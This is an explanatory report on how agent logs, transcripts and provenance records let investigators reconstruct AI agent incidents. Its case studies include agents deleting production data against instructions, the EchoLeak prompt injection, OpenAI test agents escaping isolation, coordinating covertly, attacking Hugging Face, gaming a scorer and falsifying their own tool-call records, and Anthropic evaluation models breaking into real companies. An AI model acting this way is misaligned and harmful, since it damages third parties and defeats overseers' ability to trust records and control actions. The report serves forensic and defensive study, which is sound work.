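# Event sourcing and provenance data models for reconstructing what an AI agent did

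## What an investigator must recover from an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools to carry out a task. It can read files, run commands, query databases, send messages and delete data, and it often takes many steps between one human instruction and the next. When a step does harm, an investigator has to establish what the agent did and why. The investigator may be an engineer at the company that ran the agent, the firm that supplied the model, a regulator or an expert witness. All of them depend on records that software made while the agent was working, so the design of those records largely determines what they can find out.

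Work on such records draws on the older subject of provenance. A thing's provenance is a record of what it came from, what actions produced it, and who was responsible for it. Scientists keep provenance for data sets, and operators of large websites keep timed records of the requests they serve. These methods are harder to apply to agents because much of the explanation for an agent's action is in the text of the model's input when it chose the action, which consists of instructions, documents and earlier results.

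### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops.

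The harness first assembles the context, all the text the model receives in one call. In Codex, this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, the current working directory, and, at the end, the request the user typed. The harness sends all this to the provider's server, which arranges the opening items and controls the content of one of them, the system message. A copy of what the harness sent is therefore close but not identical to what the model received.

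The model then either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, and the model's first tool call is a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the tool call and the command's output to the context, and calls the model again, which can now use the file's text. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

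Each new context contains the previous one and a little more, so the text eventually approaches the limit of what the model can take in. The harness then compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter version. An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own context and runs its own loop inside the agent's loop.

### Where the harness can make a record

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat every movement of text or state in this cycle as a place for a record. Their proposal relies heavily on hashes, short fingerprints computed from a piece of content that reveal whether the content has changed. The harness would write down:

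- when a tool result arrives, its source, the tool call that produced it, its hash and a label for how far to trust the source;
- when it assembles the context, the hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and any memories it recalls from earlier runs;
- when it compacts the context, which identifiers and user constraints survived, with a pointer to the full history;
- when the agent saves or merges long-term memories, the pieces of text that each entry came from;
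- when the agent acts, the person or component responsible and the permission or approval in force, including how often the agent has already used that approval;
- when it rolls back to an earlier state, which snapshots of the files, the history and the memory it restored.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the harness can also check that the sub-agent's permissions do not exceed the calling agent's. In all these cases the harness writes the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

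In practice, agent logs usually record less than this. Most tracing tools log prompts and tool calls, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The compaction record matters in long runs because compaction can drop users' instructions. In one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, it preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. An instruction such as "leave production alone" can therefore appear in a run's history but be missing from the context in which the agent acted.

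### An invented run

Dana asks agent A to free space on the staging system, a copy of the service used to test changes before they go live. A reads notes.md, where an outdated line lists the storage volume vol-7 as part of staging. A tells sub-agent B to delete vol-7, and B does. Every call returns success, but vol-7 held production data, the data used by the live service.

The error here lies in the relation between a line of text, a belief about a volume and an instruction from one agent to another. It was not a technical failure, since no program crashed, no permission check blocked a request, and each component carried out the request it received from another.

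A similar case occurred in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a software company. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports chief executive Jeremy Crane's account that the agent decided by itself to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which contained the production database and its backups. It had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. A single API call to the hosting company could wipe a volume without confirmation, and the agent's access tokens had broad permissions across environments.

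### Information that identifies causes, and information for reconstruction

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation to work out what information would let an investigator test a hypothesis about a cause. They distinguish system factors, which come from how developers trained and built the agent, from contextual factors, which come from the task, the tools and the available information. Their third category is cognitive errors, a term they use for observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind.

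Dana's run may include all of these. The stale line is a contextual factor. A's reliance on one unverified note is a cognitive error, because A drew a conclusion from insufficient information. A harness that let a sub-agent delete a volume without a check would be a system factor. Each requires a different repair, and an investigator needs different evidence for each. Ezell and colleagues sort that evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information.

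| Category | Information | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of harness components | System |
| Activity logs | User prompts; external information, such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Reasoning text; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | System, contextual and cognitive |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and system artifacts | System |
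| System documentation and access | Configuration (version, random seeds, temperature); access to the model and system | All three, but mainly useful for reconstruction |
| Tool information | Identity and version, permitted actions, guides, access requirements, stored data, state, errors | Contextual |

Reconstruction here means rerunning the incident under the same conditions, for instance to see which part of the input the model responded to. An investigator needs the configuration and access mainly for this purpose, but needs the model's complete inputs both to look for a cause and to set up the rerun. Even with all of this information, the rerun may go differently, because models do not reliably give the same output for the same input.

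Much of this is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and basic facts about the tools. The company would keep the full inputs and outputs of every component, its change logs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Retention limits make this harder. Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

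In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed logs of its reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts.

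Their framework does not fully cover runs that involve an attacker or several agents working together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts in academia and industry and adds reads and writes of an agent's memory, task delegation across trust boundaries, and communication between agents. Delegation covers the moment in Dana's run when A gave B its instruction.

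### Five questions

Different designs of record hold different items, so a checklist is an awkward way to compare them. The items do sort themselves, however, by the question that an investigator would use them to answer:

1. What did the agent do, and in what order?
2. What did the harness show the model?
3. What did the model reason?
4. On whose authority did the agent act?
5. Is the record complete and true?

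*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar set of questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list above omits compliance because an auditor determines it by applying a rule to the other answers.

**Actions and their order.** Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can tell little more than that something happened. In Dana's run, the equivalent would be a record of a deletion that didn't name the volume. A good transcript, which records a run's messages, tool calls and results in order, supplies the missing details. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images taken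 before and after each of the agent's actions. OpenClaw's transcripts include the arguments of every tool call and an identifier that links the call to its result. Order is harder to establish when agents work in parallel on several machines because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, the machines' clocks may disagree.

**The model's input.** OpenClaw does not keep the context it assembles, so an investigator has to approximate it from the transcript and whatever files remain. This method misses any edits a person made outside the agent's own tools. In Dana's run, for example, a colleague might correct notes.md the next morning. A record that holds only the file's name would then lead to a file that lists vol-7 correctly, and A's decision would look inexplicable. The investigator has to reconstruct B's context separately, since B may have received only an order to delete vol-7, without the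 notes.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how fast it disappears, and place the assembled context second, after the working memory of the chips that run the model. Unless someone logs the context, it is usually lost when the request ends. Even a saved request may not include everything that affected the output, because servers keep intermediate results from earlier computation to avoid repeating work. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results kept from an abandoned stretch of conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the request did not contain the abandoned text.

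**Reasoning.** The provider decides how much of the model's reasoning text leaves its servers. Bolin shows that Codex receives a summary and an encrypted version, and OpenClaw stores whatever the provider returns, which for leading models is again mostly summaries. This text is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates links that the harness recorded as they happened, links that a person or model inferred later, and links that the agent declared. The fact that A read notes.md before it called B is recorded. If A wrote "the notes list vol-7 under staging, so it is safe to delete", that link is declared. The claim that the stale line caused the deletion is an inference, which an investigator would have to test, for example by running the task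 again with the line corrected.

**Authority.** Dana authorised A to free space on staging, but she did not name vol-7, and B's order came from A. Nian and colleagues describe a log of this type of chain that records B's call to an outside service but omits that A started the task, so an investigator can see which agent made the call but cannot trace responsibility any further back. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent's transcript can show the parent agent's instruction under the role "user", so someone who reads only B's transcript could mistake it for a human request. Gruber and Hilgert resolve this by tracing the session back to the call that spawned it. An investigator also needs to know who issued the token that let B reach production data, which was the weak point in the PocketOS case.

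**Completeness and truth.** A gap in the record can have an innocent cause. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, a limit fixed in its code, so an investigator has little time to notice that vol-7 is gone and copy the logs. A gap can also be a sign of interference, as when a tool call appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript. If the record of Dana's run contains no human approval, either nobody approved the deletion or the harness had no field for approvals. In the second case, Nian and colleagues point out, an investigator cannot determine from the log whether a rule requiring approval was followed, however many other events it contains. Tamper-evident records let an investigator detect later changes to the entries that do exist.

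### Four families of record and three uses

Designers have adopted four existing kinds of record for agents. Event sourcing treats an append-only log of events as the authoritative record and computes the current state from it. This allows replay, which means recomputing a past state from recorded model and tool outputs. W3C PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes how something came about as a graph of things, activities and those responsible. Workflow provenance, which comes from scientific computing, records each task's inputs and outputs as a multi-step computation runs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for observing distributed software, records each operation as a timed span and groups the spans from one request into a trace.

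People keep such records for different purposes, and a record that is adequate for one may be inadequate for another. A developer who is debugging wants to find and fix the faulty step. The developer has the system at hand, so if a detail is missing, they can add a line of logging and try again. Monitoring tracks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. A monitor that counted errors would have raised no alarm during Dana's run.

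An investigation starts after the harm, when it is too late to add a missing field to the record. Its findings must also hold up in court or before a regulator when challenged by someone with an interest in disputing them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore treat reproducing an incident and supplying verifiable evidence of it as separate goals. An engineer who gets an agent to delete a test volume in the same way has learned something about the fault, but has not proved who deleted vol-7.

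An investigator's access also limits what they can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose agent, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has prompts, tool calls and policy logs, and can explain with medium confidence what happened in its own deployment. A regulator sees only outputs and whatever the others hand over, and the provider has meanwhile updated the model. The regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful but cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or its input.

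## The OpenAI and Hugging Face attack, reconstructed from transcripts and server logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets. OpenAI reconstructed the attack from the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning text. Hugging Face used its own server logs, plus some logs it recovered from a machine the agents had used as a base. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know which model had attacked it.

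Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts. They published an unusually full account of what evidence they lacked and how they tried to compensate for the gaps.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, which should have isolated it from the internet and the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages there for other agents.

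Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

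Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. These agents looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to search their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but expecting one gave the agents a reason to tamper with the records that investigators would later need.

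On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to help. A large share of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and her co-investigators never learned why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Nobody connected the attack with OpenAI for another week. The company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its infrastructure. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found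 the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's package store, in its investigation. The two companies could link their cases because the same few identifiers appeared in both sets of records.

### Which transcripts the investigators received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their main evidence was the message board and the transcripts.

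OpenAI's copy of the board's storage area held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these were fragments, because an entry could hold only a short text and agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They also looked through the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher, and these did not appear to be intentional communication.

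OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts during the first visit, then about 200 more. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address or of the vulnerabilities involved. That method finds agents that took steps the searcher already knows about, but it can miss an agent that assigned work to others or worked on an earlier stage.

On the second visit, the investigators used the board to measure how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found transcripts for 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, the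 first 285 or so transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. There were 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, bringing the total with the earlier set to about 1,300. An outsider can state and test this rule, which does not depend on anyone's prior idea of which steps mattered.

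From the larger set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred on the board, was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They could also now check whether each name on the board referred to a single agent throughout, which they had been unsure about.

An agent that joined the attack without using the main board would still be missing. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, including other parts of Artifactory, an external file service and data sets on Hugging Face. They judged that these carried a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory used the main board.

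### Times taken from clocks the agents saw

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could put a thousand parallel runs on one timeline or say which agent had made a discovery first.

However, the agents' tool calls had often returned the current time incidentally. An agent might run a command that prints the date, or receive a reply from a web server with the current time attached. The investigators had an AI agent write a script to extract these times. The script checked that each one came from the tool call in question, since a date in an old document doesn't show when an agent read it. It also discarded times that contradicted the order of the transcript.

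Between two clock readings, the investigators spread the intervening steps evenly. If an agent saw the clock at times *t*₀ and *t*₁, and *n* steps lay between the readings, their estimate for step *k* was

*t*ₖ = *t*₀ + (*k* / *n*) × (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

If two readings twenty steps apart are 10:00 and 10:10, the fifth step after the first reading is estimated at 10:02:30. The formula assumes that every step takes the same time, so a single slow command shifts the estimates around it. For steps before the first reading or after the last, the investigators extended the line if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise, they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

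Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known clock readings and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, and 99.8% were under five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings come in clusters. A hidden reading usually has another close by, while a typical action in a sparse stretch does not. Estimates in sparse stretches and near the ends of a transcript could be hours off, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. They therefore also asked OpenAI to look up the true times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings were right to within a few seconds, and the ten interpolated times to within a few minutes.

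The times in OpenAI's table of events are close to the investigators'. The table puts the posting of the credentials at 09:41 on 10 July (the investigators give about 09:40), the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July (about 04:40), and the first command executed on one at 16:07 that afternoon (about 16:00). The agreement is not wholly independent, because the investigators took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

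Errors of this size matter little in a history of a five-day campaign, but they matter more when agents react to each other within seconds. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. If one had objected, investigators could not have reliably determined from the reconstructed times whether the agent read the objection before going ahead.

### Who wrote each message

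Agents put names on their messages, but any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Several then began to sign messages cryptographically, so a reader could check that two messages came from the same key holder. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. The tens of thousands of other messages were unsigned, and the names on them were unverified.

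The investigators tested authorship on a fresh sample of 100 messages, excluding files, from 7 to 13 July. They instructed an AI agent to search every transcript for the tool call that posted each message. It found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent responsible, or a script that agent had written, but not the exact call, and it could not trace the remaining message.

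Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The sample behind the second figure had 93 successes in 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%.

Once an investigator has the tool call, they can read the reasoning text that preceded a message, and then the reasoning of the agents that read it. The investigators used this to follow assignments from one agent to the next. Of 30 runs they picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the same coordinating agent. A and B had the same relation in Dana's run, but here it was repeated across hundreds of agents, with no person like Dana behind the assignments. OpenAI had instructed every agent to use only the specified vulnerability. An agent that took an assignment from the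 board was taking an order from a peer with no more authority than its own.

The comparison also showed why a tool call is poor evidence that the call succeeded. The investigators built a second database from the transcripts alone, and it contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board held. Some were duplicates, but the investigators suspected that a larger share were messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for instance because the text was too long.

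### Lost and false entries

Containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. This erased everything after that point from both the transcript and the agent's context, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

Other transcripts break off early. In one case, a message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after the last entry in its author's transcript. The agent had started a background program that posted messages by itself, so the transcript recorded the tool call but not its later effects.

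The investigators could not restore what the resets had erased, so they could only estimate how much was gone. A first calculation put the loss at 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents had found the board. The investigators thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The missing parts, though small, may not be typical, because some agents considered provoking a reset to erase evidence, and a successful attempt would have removed its own traces. The investigators thought success was unlikely because agents on the board had reported repeated failures.

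The copy of the board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. In the transcripts, no attempt to alter or delete a message succeeded, but the investigators had no transcripts of the later break-in.

Agents had deliberately falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. In the examples they published, the reasoning text beside the false entry describes the test and its success. A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning text to fool the scorer found none. The reasoning text, usually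 the weaker evidence, therefore served as a check on the recorded actions.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Its graders and monitors may read a different log, or the company may be referring to other attempts. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

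### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that models process). Even at an average of one million, 1,300 transcripts would hold about as much text as 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

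The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or thinking about alerting a human. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, sometimes had sub-agents look through the complete transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The humans then checked selected passages, but could not check everything because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

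Some of the errors were ordinary. An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended heavily on how the model interpreted its instructions. The final search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50%.

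More subtly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The second agent made the same mistake as the attacking agents by assuming the board could give permission.

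GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without it. Their figures are more reliable where someone can check them against a tool call or a known time than where a model had to judge an agent's motives.

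Hugging Face had turned to AI for the same reason. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands to a model, and Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, these models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. By Hugging Face's account, the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's investigators met similar filters at first, but OpenAI could turn them off.

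### What the 17,600 actions are

Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped by Hugging Face into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

Most of these events come from the agents' own logs, not from Hugging Face's servers. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face explains that the agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another cloud provider and used it as their base. While cutting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It reconstructed the agents' actions from those logs and then matched them with records from its own servers.

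noze lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, a total of 17,613. About 4,900 of these came before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and a company with only its own server logs would have known little about those first two days. The sandbox logs were also incomplete, and agents had other routes to Hugging Face, so the roughly 17,600 actions that the company recovered are not a full count of the attack.

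The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so the logs were not always readable. A simple search turned up only a quarter of the secrets that the company eventually found in them. Its analysts found the rest after working out the encoding.

### What each side could see

Only Hugging Face could establish what had happened to its own systems. A transcript can show that an agent requested a file and received something, but not that nobody changed a package elsewhere on the server. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five data sets connected with the benchmark and its sister test, CyberGym. According to noze, Hugging Face's network records ruled out a bulk copy of an internal database, and its published software still matched the expected hashes.

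Hugging Face had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning text, so it could only infer why they had come. In the passage Schneier quotes, it describes a single agent that wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The transcripts showed about 700 attackers and a more complicated aim. The investigators had a model examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. Nobody checked these labels in detail. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts and more, nevertheless describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The five data sets the agents read are consistent with either motive.

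The accounts also disagree about when some events happened. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows commands running with full administrator rights in the outside sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox, which may have recorded activity that OpenAI did not find.

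A second disagreement is about when the message board started. OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first one on the main board at about 23:00. By their account, the agent that founded the board had spent the previous seven hours creating test entries to see what the system would allow. The times may differ because a test entry and a message are the same operation in a server log, while the reasoning text shows when the agent first meant another agent to read one.

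OpenAI also had its models' training records, which nobody else could examine. It reviewed the reasoning text of millions of earlier runs and found that agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, which records of the attack itself could not have shown.

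### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions. That period leaves out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, and it ends before 19 July, when agents broke much further into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The investigators also had little evidence from the first part of the period. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its Artifactory system after agents had compromised it. OpenAI told them that the replacement had erased the messages on the old board. Yet OpenAI writes that it preserved the old system's storage, and its table of events lists messages from as early as May. OpenAI could therefore describe a period that the outside team could barely check.

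OpenAI's conduct was also out of scope. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI disclosed this itself, but nobody from outside has examined the decision. METR had earlier described what an independent investigation of such an incident could look like. Compared with that description, this investigation left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

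OpenAI had closed off access to the internal model, so the investigators could not run it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on its staff to supply the data they requested. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the terms of the arrangement. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, so readers often have only a paraphrase.

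These terms would matter more in a legal dispute. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecutor would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew in June, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess. noze similarly objects that Hugging Face's timeline is the victim's own account and that no independent forensic team has confirmed it.

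METR took no payment, though it accepted the free credits. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

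The investigators also credit OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions during a busy period. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data to check whether they had seen all the relevant activity, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data because assembling more would take substantial time. Four days later, the investigators told OpenAI in a draft that most of the attack was probably missing from their transcripts. OpenAI confirmed the gap with its own test and invited them back to study the larger set.

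## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its stored transcripts to see whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic had no known incident to start from, whereas OpenAI's investigators knew that an attack had taken place and had to find the transcripts that showed it. Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed a fourth. Within six weeks of its first report, the company also withdrew its explanation of why the models had acted as they did.

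### The first search

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, the agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a machine and retrieving a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

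- Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its fictional target. It found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it in four separate runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
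- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the transcripts were the only records likely to reveal them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

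### The runs it missed

In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said the July review had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. It chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently.

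One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the cases Anthropic had reported as the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, a conspicuous sign of trouble that was visible only in the transcript. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

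In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those where Claude "could have obtained internet access", but in September it described them as those where Anthropic had *believed* Claude could have. The incidents had happened because nobody at either company knew which environments were connected to the internet, so the companies' beliefs were a poor guide to which runs needed checking.

An inventory would have avoided some of this dependence. The harness, or whatever system launches the runs, could log each run when it starts, with an identifier, the model version, the environment and its builder, the date, the result of an actual network test, and where the transcript will be stored. An investigator could then request every run in Irregular's environments and check that each had a transcript. Without an inventory, an investigator cannot tell from 141,006 complete transcripts whether another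 is missing. At OpenAI, the agents' message board had served as a rough substitute for an inventory, since each message implied a transcript. Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent working alone, so there was no similar substitute.

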